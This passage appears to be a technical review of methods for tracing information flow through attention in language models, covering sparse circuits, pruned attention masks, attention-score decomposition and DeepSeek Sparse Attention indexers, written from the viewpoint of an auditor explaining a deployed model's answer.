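A list of heads and edges doesn't show what information they move. An attribution graph helps show this by tracing how features influence one another and the answer. To get the features, researchers train a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the imitated outputs of several later layers. A concept that persists through the network then needs only one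 node in the graph instead of one per layer.

Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the dense and sparsified GPT-2 models, with 24,576 features per layer. They used the frozen-attention method described earlier to measure how much of the influence between features passed through each head and each attention edge (key-query pair). Across ten graphs, 90% of the influence between two features passed through, on average, 16.1 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the dense one.

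For the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, 82 of the initial 459 features remained after minor ones were removed. Five key-query pairs, each in a different head, account for 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the logit of "small". In the dense model, it takes more than forty heads to account for the same share.

The graph makes the five edges a good hypothesis, but its scores come from an approximation of the model. The 80% also refers to the sum of absolute values, so it can include both edges that push the answer up and edges that push it down. Closing the five gates and measuring $y$ would test the claim directly. Replacing only the value vectors with those from the "hot" prompt would then show whether the edges carry the word itself or a signal that is the same for both prompts.

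Kamath and colleagues did run interventions of this sort on a similar prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dense model. They use two calculations. Query-key attribution splits an attention score into products of features, as described earlier, to explain why a head reads from a position. The head loading measures how much of the influence between two features passes through that head:

$$\text{loading} = z_s z_t\left(d_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s\right) w$$

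Here $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $d_s$ and $d_t$ are their directions, and $w$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. The loading is zero if the weight is zero.

In a dense model, the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream in terms of features after every layer, so that each step in the graph passes through only one attention layer. With this approach, however, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

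The researchers gave the model the prompt `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, which it completes with "grand". A limited set of heads carries the influence from features for "small" to features for "large". Query-key attribution suggested that these heads respond partly to "opposite" features on the query side and partly to "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to suggest "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. These results are stronger evidence than the attribution scores alone, because the interventions could have left the model's answer unchanged.

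The method still leaves gaps. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues showed that "correct answer" features attract the heads, but they couldn't fully show how the model computes those features, because errors in the feature description obscured the inputs from other tokens. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add that head loadings in dense models usually spread over many heads and don't give simple attention circuits. Sparse attention could help with this, and the drop from more than forty heads to five is a promising example.

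### How a small circuit can misdescribe the model

Gao and colleagues made a model's weights sparse and left its attention dense. They trained models on Python code with most weights set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned a mask that switched each internal node on or off, setting switched-off nodes to their average value. They trained the mask to keep few nodes while still solving the task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar loss.

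The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits worked on their own, and removing them from the full model made it perform much worse.

They also used one circuit to predict a failure. The circuit counts open brackets by averaging a signal over all tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did make mistakes closing nested lists that were long enough, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on unfamiliar prompts is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly right.

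In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small models of the same kind on children's stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but found four signs that the pruning method can produce a circuit the original model doesn't use.

He gave it a nonsense task, in which the model had to complete `when leo went to the woods,` with "is" and the same sentence about a girl with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Training on stories would not teach the nonsense rule, so the mask search must have assembled it from parts that serve other purposes.

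In the original model, a head that helps choose the pronoun reads mainly from the name. Pruning removed the nodes that compute the head's queries and keys, so in the pruned circuit it reads equally from every token. The circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value nodes respond almost only to names. A trace of the pruned circuit would therefore misreport which tokens the head reads from in the original model.

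Drori also found that pruning changed what some nodes responded to. One responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The clearest test ran pruned circuits on prompts unlike those used for pruning. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to complete sentences such as `when leo went to the shop, mia urged` with "him". Every pruning prompt named one boy and one girl, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender prompts, so it couldn't have been using the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those 77 circuits got nearly all the same-gender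 prompts wrong.

Normalisation may explain part of the problem. Removing nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what remains. A few nodes that contribute only weakly to the right answer can therefore have a strong effect. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this correction isn't enough by itself.

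Drori switched off nodes by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on his post, citing "our experiments", had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence of changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp". Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that using averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with those from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right.

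Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a mistake. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this distinction by finding that many single weights in such models, including one of Drori's, have an understandable role. How a model becomes sparse may also matter. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), vision transformers that had weights removed after training had larger circuits than the dense model, and at 90% sparsity those circuits were also slightly less faithful.

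The critique applies only partly to the circuits of Draye and colleagues. They ranked components by a fixed rule and did not train a mask to reach the answer, which gives far less room to assemble a new mechanism. Keeping only the listed edges is also a milder change in their sparse models, where most edges were already closed. But the risk doesn't disappear, and Drori's results suggest three additions to the procedure:

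- Compare the attention weights in the reduced model with those in the full model. If a listed head now reads from other positions, the circuit works differently.
- Run the test with the normalisation factors free and with them fixed.
- Include prompts on which two plausible rules give different answers. For "large", one such prompt is `Another word for "large" is "`, where a circuit that produces "small" whenever it sees "large" would fail.

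Another commenter on Drori's post proposes a stricter version of the keep-only test. Removing everything outside the circuit at once can hide errors, because the removed parts may have opposing effects that cancel. Instead, an optimiser searches for the subset of outside parts whose removal most changes the model's answer. If the answer still holds after that removal, the listed parts probably suffice. The optimiser must use one subset for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit noise in individual prompts and make a faithful circuit fail.

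### A patching test of concentrated attention

If sparse attention shows where a model moves information, patching a layer with concentrated attention should have a larger effect than patching one with diffuse attention. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) ran a small test of this in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with two layers, one head per layer and 4,051 parameters, on groups of three symbols in random order. The symbols stand for a cause and two effects, and each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's alphabet. After seeing an effect, a good model has to estimate the cause.

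In every model, one layer had more concentrated attention than the other. The paper calls this layer sparse, but it uses ordinary softmax, so none of the visible weights need be exactly zero. To find out which layer mattered, Mohammadpour and Franke took two sequences whose final groups differed only in the last visible symbol. They copied one layer's attention output at that symbol from the second run into the first and calculated

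$$R = \frac{(\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{first}})\cdot(\ell_{\text{second}} - \ell_{\text{first}})}{\lVert \ell_{\text{second}} - \ell_{\text{first}}\rVert^2},$$

where each $\ell$ is the list of logits for all symbols. $R$ is 1 if the patch moves the logits all the way towards the second run and 0 if it doesn't move them in that direction at all. Unlike a difference between two logits, it covers the whole vocabulary, but it ignores any side effect at right angles to the expected change.

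Attention was concentrated in the first layer in 31 models and in the second layer in 14. In both groups, patching the concentrated layer recovered much of the difference, while patching the diffuse layer recovered almost nothing. Patching both layers worked no better than patching the concentrated one alone. In these models, the shape of the attention pattern correctly indicated which layer carried the information.

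However, the weights didn't show which symbols were informative. The concentrated layer's pattern depended only on position, and the layer roughly averaged the current symbol with the earlier one in the group. The distinction between cause and effect was already in the symbols' vectors.

Attention also carried only part of the information. Patching the residual connection alone, which carries the last symbol's own vector forward, recovered 0.469 of the difference. A trace that lists only attention edges would leave out that share, so the test should also patch the residual stream at the final position.

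## Tracing a model that is already in use

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer questions about contracts, and an auditor has to find out which clause led to a particular answer. If the model uses dense attention, the auditor can train gates into a copy of it, or leave its weights unchanged and try to extract a sparse trace. If the model already uses sparse attention, the auditor can start from the attention weights that are already zero.

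| Approach | What the analyst examines | Which model the trace describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsify a copy | A retrained model with few open edges | The copy |
| Extract a sparse trace | The original weights, in some methods with part of the attention masked | The original, if masking doesn't change how it works |
| Use built-in sparsity | The positions that the deployed model selects | The deployed model |

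All three need access to the model's internal values. An outside auditor can therefore use them only on models with downloadable weights, unless the developer cooperates.

### A sparsified copy

Draye and colleagues checked how much of the dense GPT-2's circuitry remains in their sparsified version. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, they ranked the heads of each model by activation patching and compared the highest-ranked ones. About 40–50% of these top heads were the same in both models.

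The paper doesn't state how many heads were compared, and longer lists overlap more by chance. On the copying prompt, the sparse model needed 9 heads and the dense model needed 61. Two random sets of 9 from GPT-2's 144 heads would share about 6% of their heads on average, while two random sets of 61 would share about 42%. The overlap is therefore good evidence of shared structure only if the lists were short.

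To compare edges, they counted the open edges in each sparse head and took the same number of edges with the largest attention weights from the corresponding dense head. Across 300 passages of web text, 5–10% of these edges matched, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

Part of this mismatch may come from how it was measured. Dense heads often put their largest weights on the first token, which the sparse heads rarely attend to after the early layers. A function that moved from one head to another would also count as a mismatch. Comparing the edges by their effect on the output would be fairer, but the results so far don't justify treating the sparse copy's edges as those of the original model.

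Draye and colleagues reply that they intended training to reorganise the dense model's computation into simpler pathways, not to preserve its circuits, so they expect the two models to differ. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants an easier model to understand, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain the original.

Draye and colleagues found that adding a penalty for differences between the copy's and the original's predicted probabilities makes training more stable and keeps the copy's behavior close to the original's. But the two models can still give the same answer using different tokens. If a contract states its end date in one clause and repeats it in a summary, the original might use the clause and the copy the summary.

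A trace of the copy is still useful as a hypothesis about the original. The auditor can check that both models give the same answer to the prompt, then test the listed positions by intervening in the original. If the company replaces the original with the copy, the trace describes the model in use, and the overlap no longer matters.

Studying a copy is a poor way to find rare hidden behavior, such as an unusual response to one particular phrase. More than a million training steps could remove such a response, or change what triggers it, while barely affecting the average loss.

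### Pruning attention masks for long texts

Contracts can be long, and the attention weights of a single head on a 100,000-token text take up 20 gigabytes. Storing them for every head of even a small model takes several terabytes. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, avoid this by searching for a sparse mask for each head without computing all its scores. They adapted the search from HiP attention, a method for running models faster on long texts. It works as follows:

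1. Divide the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, which is about a sentence.
2. For each block of reading positions, divide the text into $k$ ranges of equal length.
3. Split every range in half. Score each half by its first block, using the largest dot product between any query in the reading block and any key in that first block.
4. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each remaining range is a single block.

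A text of 131,072 tokens has 4,096 blocks. With $k = 8$, the search starts with eight ranges of 512 blocks each, and nine rounds of halving reduce each range to a single block. The search scores 16 blocks per round, so it needs 144 scores for each reading block instead of up to 4,096.

This shortcut can miss important blocks because the search uses the first block of each half to represent the whole half. If the clause that matters is in the middle of a half that starts with boilerplate, the search may discard it in the first round and never return to it. A block's absence from the mask therefore doesn't show that the head gave it little weight.

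To choose $k$, Rosser and colleagues run the masked model and look for the smallest value at which it still produces two consecutive tokens of its original output. In their tests, a model that matched two tokens usually reproduced the rest of the output too. They leave the first three layers dense because pruning them does more damage.

Because of the dense layers, the masks can't rule out any part of the original text. In each dense layer, the last position can read every earlier token, so the backward search from the section on paths would find a route from every token to the answer. The masks can still show which blocks the later layers read.

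Rosser and colleagues first applied the method to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved maths problems in up to 10,000 tokens. The masks removed 97–99% of the links between tokens. The researchers looked for "thought anchors", steps with an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning. They took heavy attention from later text as a sign that a block of text was an anchor. The same blocks stood out before and after pruning, but the attention heads in which they stood out changed with the length of the text.

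In a 10,000-token text, one head has about 50 million visible pairs of positions. Keeping even 1% of them leaves about 500,000, or about 490 pairs of blocks. An analyst would still have to decide which heads and blocks to look at.

In a second test, Google's Gemma 3 1B had to find a planted fact in texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. The masks removed 90–96% of the links, and the route from the fact to the output remained visible. At 1,000 tokens, the model found the fact with $k = 6$ but not with $k = 3$. Subtracting the $k = 3$ masks from the $k = 6$ masks left the links that only the successful run had, including two visible routes from the fact to the output. This is better evidence than a mask alone, because it connects a set of links to a change in the answer. But the two runs differed in many links, so the comparison doesn't show which ones the model needed.

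A fixed $k$ also prunes more heavily near the end of a text, because later positions have more blocks to choose from. With some settings, the model failed to find facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting $k$ vary with position.

The paper states that the method "makes no causal claims". The method also leaves out the MLPs and residual connections, and the paper describes the two-token criterion as a practical shortcut. At best, the criterion shows that the remaining links are sufficient. The model may use those links differently once the others are removed, as in Drori's pruned circuits.

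In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) obtain masks for an unchanged model from the text it writes. They divide a long document into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens and prompt the model to write a tag listing the segments it needs. The software then hides the other segments from the attention layers that can read the whole text, until the model writes a closing tag. On 15 long-text tasks, Gemma-4-31B attended to 46% fewer tokens with this method, and its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.1%.

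A segment number is much easier to read than a mask. But a hidden segment can still contribute, because the model reads the whole document before the question, and the question's vectors stay visible. The special prompt also requires a new run, which may differ from the one the auditor wants to explain.

### Splitting an attention score into directions

A mask shows where a head read but not why. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, look for the reason in the head's own weights. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and a standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate directions. Leaving aside constant terms, the score becomes a sum:

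$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{r=1}^{64} \sigma_r\,(u_r \cdot x_i)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each $u_r$ is a direction in the vector at the reading position, $v_r$ is the corresponding direction in the vector at the source position, and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the pair. A term is large when both vectors have strong components along their directions and those components have the same sign. Each GPT-2 head has 64 terms because its queries and keys each have 64 numbers. Kamath and colleagues' query-key attribution also splits a score into products, but it needs a separately trained set of features.

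Usually only a few terms matter. Franco and Crovella find the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less and treat it as noise. If a score of 8.5 consists of the terms 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.8 and −1.2, the last four add up to −0.5 and count as noise, which leaves 6 and 3. In GPT-2, this rule usually leaves 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mainly uses one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens uses many because it has to compare the two vectors in full. The sparsity is in the terms of the score, and the attention itself remains dense.

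Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a reason to expect these directions to be meaningful. In small artificial models with known features, training aligned the directions with the features that the head had to compare. They also prove that this happens under certain conditions, such as when the features are spread evenly through the space. In real models, where the true features are unknown, they could test only indirect predictions, such as that a few terms should make up most of a score.

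To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella start from a head that puts more than half its attention weight on one source. They measure how much each earlier head wrote along the important directions, keep the smallest group of heads that accounts for 70% of the total, and repeat the process from each of those heads. Without the restriction to important directions, a large share of the earlier heads would appear to contribute.

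They then tested individual connections on 256 IOI prompts. Removing what one head wrote along the important directions nearly always lowered the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one, and doubling that contribution raised it. These edits typically changed the length of the residual vector by less than 1%, so the drop in the logit difference probably didn't come from pushing the network into an abnormal state.

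The most frequent connections involved 69% of the heads in the circuit that earlier researchers found for this task, but only 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. The other heads may be false positives or parts of the circuit that the earlier work missed.

### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improve on a later version of this method, attention-causal communication (ACC). Their version, ACC++, looks for what earlier components wrote that caused a head to attend to a particular position:

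1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a large attention weight between them.
2. Write the vector at the reading position as the sum of everything that earlier heads, MLPs and the token's initial vector contributed.
3. Split each contribution along the head's directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by how much they raise the attention weight, then remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

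The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It identifies the earlier heads that sent a signal to the destination and source positions, then repeats these steps for each of those heads.

Measuring the effect on the attention weight avoids false leads that the earlier version's approximation, based on the raw score, could produce. A component that raises every position's score equally may make up most of a raw score, but it doesn't change how the head divides its attention among positions.

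The traces are much smaller as a result. For IOI in GPT-2, the average trace shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154. In Gemma-2 2B, it shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 and 215. A trace of that size is still a lot to read for one sentence, though a trace for choosing a pronoun in the same model had only 8 components and 7 connections.

A language model then writes a short description of each signal, based on texts where the signal is strong, and a second step checks whether the description fits those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals are interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a vague description can pass if it does better than chance.

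ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so it can reveal differences that averaging over prompts would hide. For the prompt `Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to`, an important head in GPT-2 identifies "Kelly" using signals described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient's name comes first, that cue would pick out the wrong person, and the same head instead uses more general signals about sentence structure. An auditor who used a circuit averaged over both kinds of prompt could therefore give the wrong reason for a particular answer.

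ACC++ describes the original model directly, using one ordinary run with no retraining, masks or second prompt. It removes signals only in a side calculation for the head in question, so it explains why the head attended to a position but not whether that attention affected the answer. Franco and colleagues also removed some of the selected signals from the running model on IOI prompts, and this often changed its performance.

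The trace also stops at MLPs. If an MLP wrote the signal that caused a head to attend to a token, ACC++ can identify that MLP but not which of its inputs produced the signal, so the trace doesn't always lead back to words in the prompt. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that they choose the threshold by a rule of thumb.

### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Some widely used models already limit what each position can read. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in 2025 to make long texts cheaper to process. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the design. Before each attention layer, a small component called the indexer gives every earlier position a score:

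$$I_{ij} = \sum_h w_{ih}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q^I_{ih}\cdot k^I_j\right)$$

The indexer has its own small queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$, separate from those of the attention layer. The index $h$ runs over the indexer's heads, and the model computes the weights $w_{ih}$ from the reading position. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if two indexer heads have dot products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. The layer then applies ordinary softmax attention to only the 2,048 positions with the highest scores.

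This is top-k selection in which a separate component does the scoring and all the heads in a layer share one list. At the end of a 131,072-token text, each layer's list contains 1.6% of the positions, which rules out the rest as direct sources in that layer.

The selection still leaves far too many edges to read. Every head gives a weight above zero to every position on the list, which makes 2,048 edges per head. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 layers with 128 heads each for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a single reading position has about 16 million edges. A dense model of the same shape would have about a billion. Information from a token missing from the last position's lists may still reach that position through other positions. On prompts of 2,048 tokens or fewer, the selection excludes nothing.

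As with ordinary top-k, an excluded position can still matter as a competitor, because the indexer scores every position before selecting any. An analyst has to use the indexer's score to see how close a position came to being selected, since the attention layer's own query and key didn't determine the selection.

### What the indexer learns to select

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing dense model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. In the first stage, the researchers froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps. They added up the attention weights of all the heads in a layer, rescaled the totals to sum to one, and trained the indexer to predict the result. In the second stage, they switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on about 944 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports no substantial loss of performance compared with the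 dense model.

In both stages, the indexer learned only by imitating attention weights. The prediction error trained the rest of the model but not the indexer. The indexer's selections therefore share the weaknesses of attention weights as a guide to importance. For example, if many heads put weight on a default position with a small value vector, a well-trained indexer will select that position.

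Being on the list is also weak evidence that a token mattered, because a single head can be enough to put it there. With 128 heads, a position that gets more than one sixteenth of one head's weight has more than 1/2,048 of the layer's total. Fewer than 2,048 positions can have such a large share, so a perfect indexer would always include it, even if the other 127 heads gave it no weight. A token's absence from the list is more informative, but real indexers make mistakes. The second stage of training corrects them only among the selected positions, because an important token that was wrongly excluded adds nothing to the indexer's loss.

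Other developers have adopted DSA. Dilbaz and colleagues list GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) adds GLM-5.3. These models select positions as part of their normal operation, so a trace of the selected positions describes the model that people use. But to interpret the trace, an analyst has to know how the model and the software running it produce the list of positions.

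Some layers use a list of tokens selected for another layer. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that neighbouring layers in a 30-billion-parameter DSA model share 70–100% of their selected tokens. They could remove three quarters of the indexers and have the layers without one reuse an earlier layer's list. This caused little loss of quality, provided they chose carefully which layers kept an indexer. GLM-5.2 runs an indexer in only one of every four layers.

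The lists overlap less in the larger models. Dilbaz and colleagues divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. For neighbouring layers, the result was 0.42 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 in GLM-5, so lists of equal length would share about 59% and 41% of their tokens. Even so, when layers used an earlier layer's list instead of their own, accuracy on long-text benchmarks stayed within a few percentage points of IndexCache's.

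Using a neighbour's list replaces about 41% of the selected tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59% in GLM-5. Since the models still do well, many of the selected tokens can't be necessary for the tasks in question. The necessary ones may be in both lists.

The software can also change the list. On texts of a million tokens, scoring and selection take more than half the time needed to read the prompt, so engineers are replacing the full search with faster approximations. One of them, HiSA, first selects blocks of neighbouring tokens by their average key. Park and Hwu found that on GLM-5.3, HiSA's lists contained 83.9% of the positions that a full search would have chosen in texts of 16,000 tokens, but only 41.8% at 256,000. Their method groups similar keys instead. At a million tokens, it found 17 percentage points more of the full search's positions than HiSA did, at nearly the same speed. An auditor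 should therefore save the lists from the original run, since a rerun with other software may select different tokens.

### When a selected slot is several tokens

In later DeepSeek models, an item on the list represents a group of tokens rather than a single position. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer for texts of up to a million tokens. One kind compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then uses an indexer to select entries. It also attends to a small window of uncompressed recent tokens. The other kind compresses much larger groups and applies dense attention to all the resulting entries.

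Park and Hwu note that in the smaller version, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each entry the indexer scores represents four tokens. Ho and colleagues count 21 layers that select 512 of these entries and 20 layers that read entries of 128 tokens each. The 512 selected entries cover 2,048 tokens, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. If one of them contains the words "shall not be liable", the trace can't show whether the model used "not". Removing the entry wouldn't show this either, because it would remove all four tokens. To find out, the analyst would have to change the word in the text and run the model again.

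The other 20 layers compress a million tokens into about 7,800 entries of 128 tokens each and give every entry a weight above zero. Nearly every token therefore has some route to the answer through a compressed entry, so a clause can't be ruled out as a source just because the first group of layers didn't select its entry.

The compression also differs between versions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model whose first two layers read only nearby tokens. The other 38 use a newer form of compressed attention, each with its own setting for how many tokens go into an entry. An analyst has to look up this setting before translating a selected entry back into words.

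### Testing whether the selected tokens matter

The results above cover benchmark accuracy, speed, the overlap between layers, and how well a fast search reproduces the indexer's list. None of these measures whether the selected tokens are the ones an answer depended on. For example, the fast search could have 100% recall against a full search even if the indexer had left out the decisive clause.

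DeepSeek has published the weights of V3.2, so anyone with enough hardware could apply the intervention tests from the previous section. For the contract question, an analyst would remove one clause's tokens from the lists of all later positions in every layer, and compare the damage with that from removing randomly chosen tokens from the same lists. The analyst should also force some excluded tokens onto the lists. If the answer then changes to match that of a dense version of the model, the indexer had left out something that mattered.
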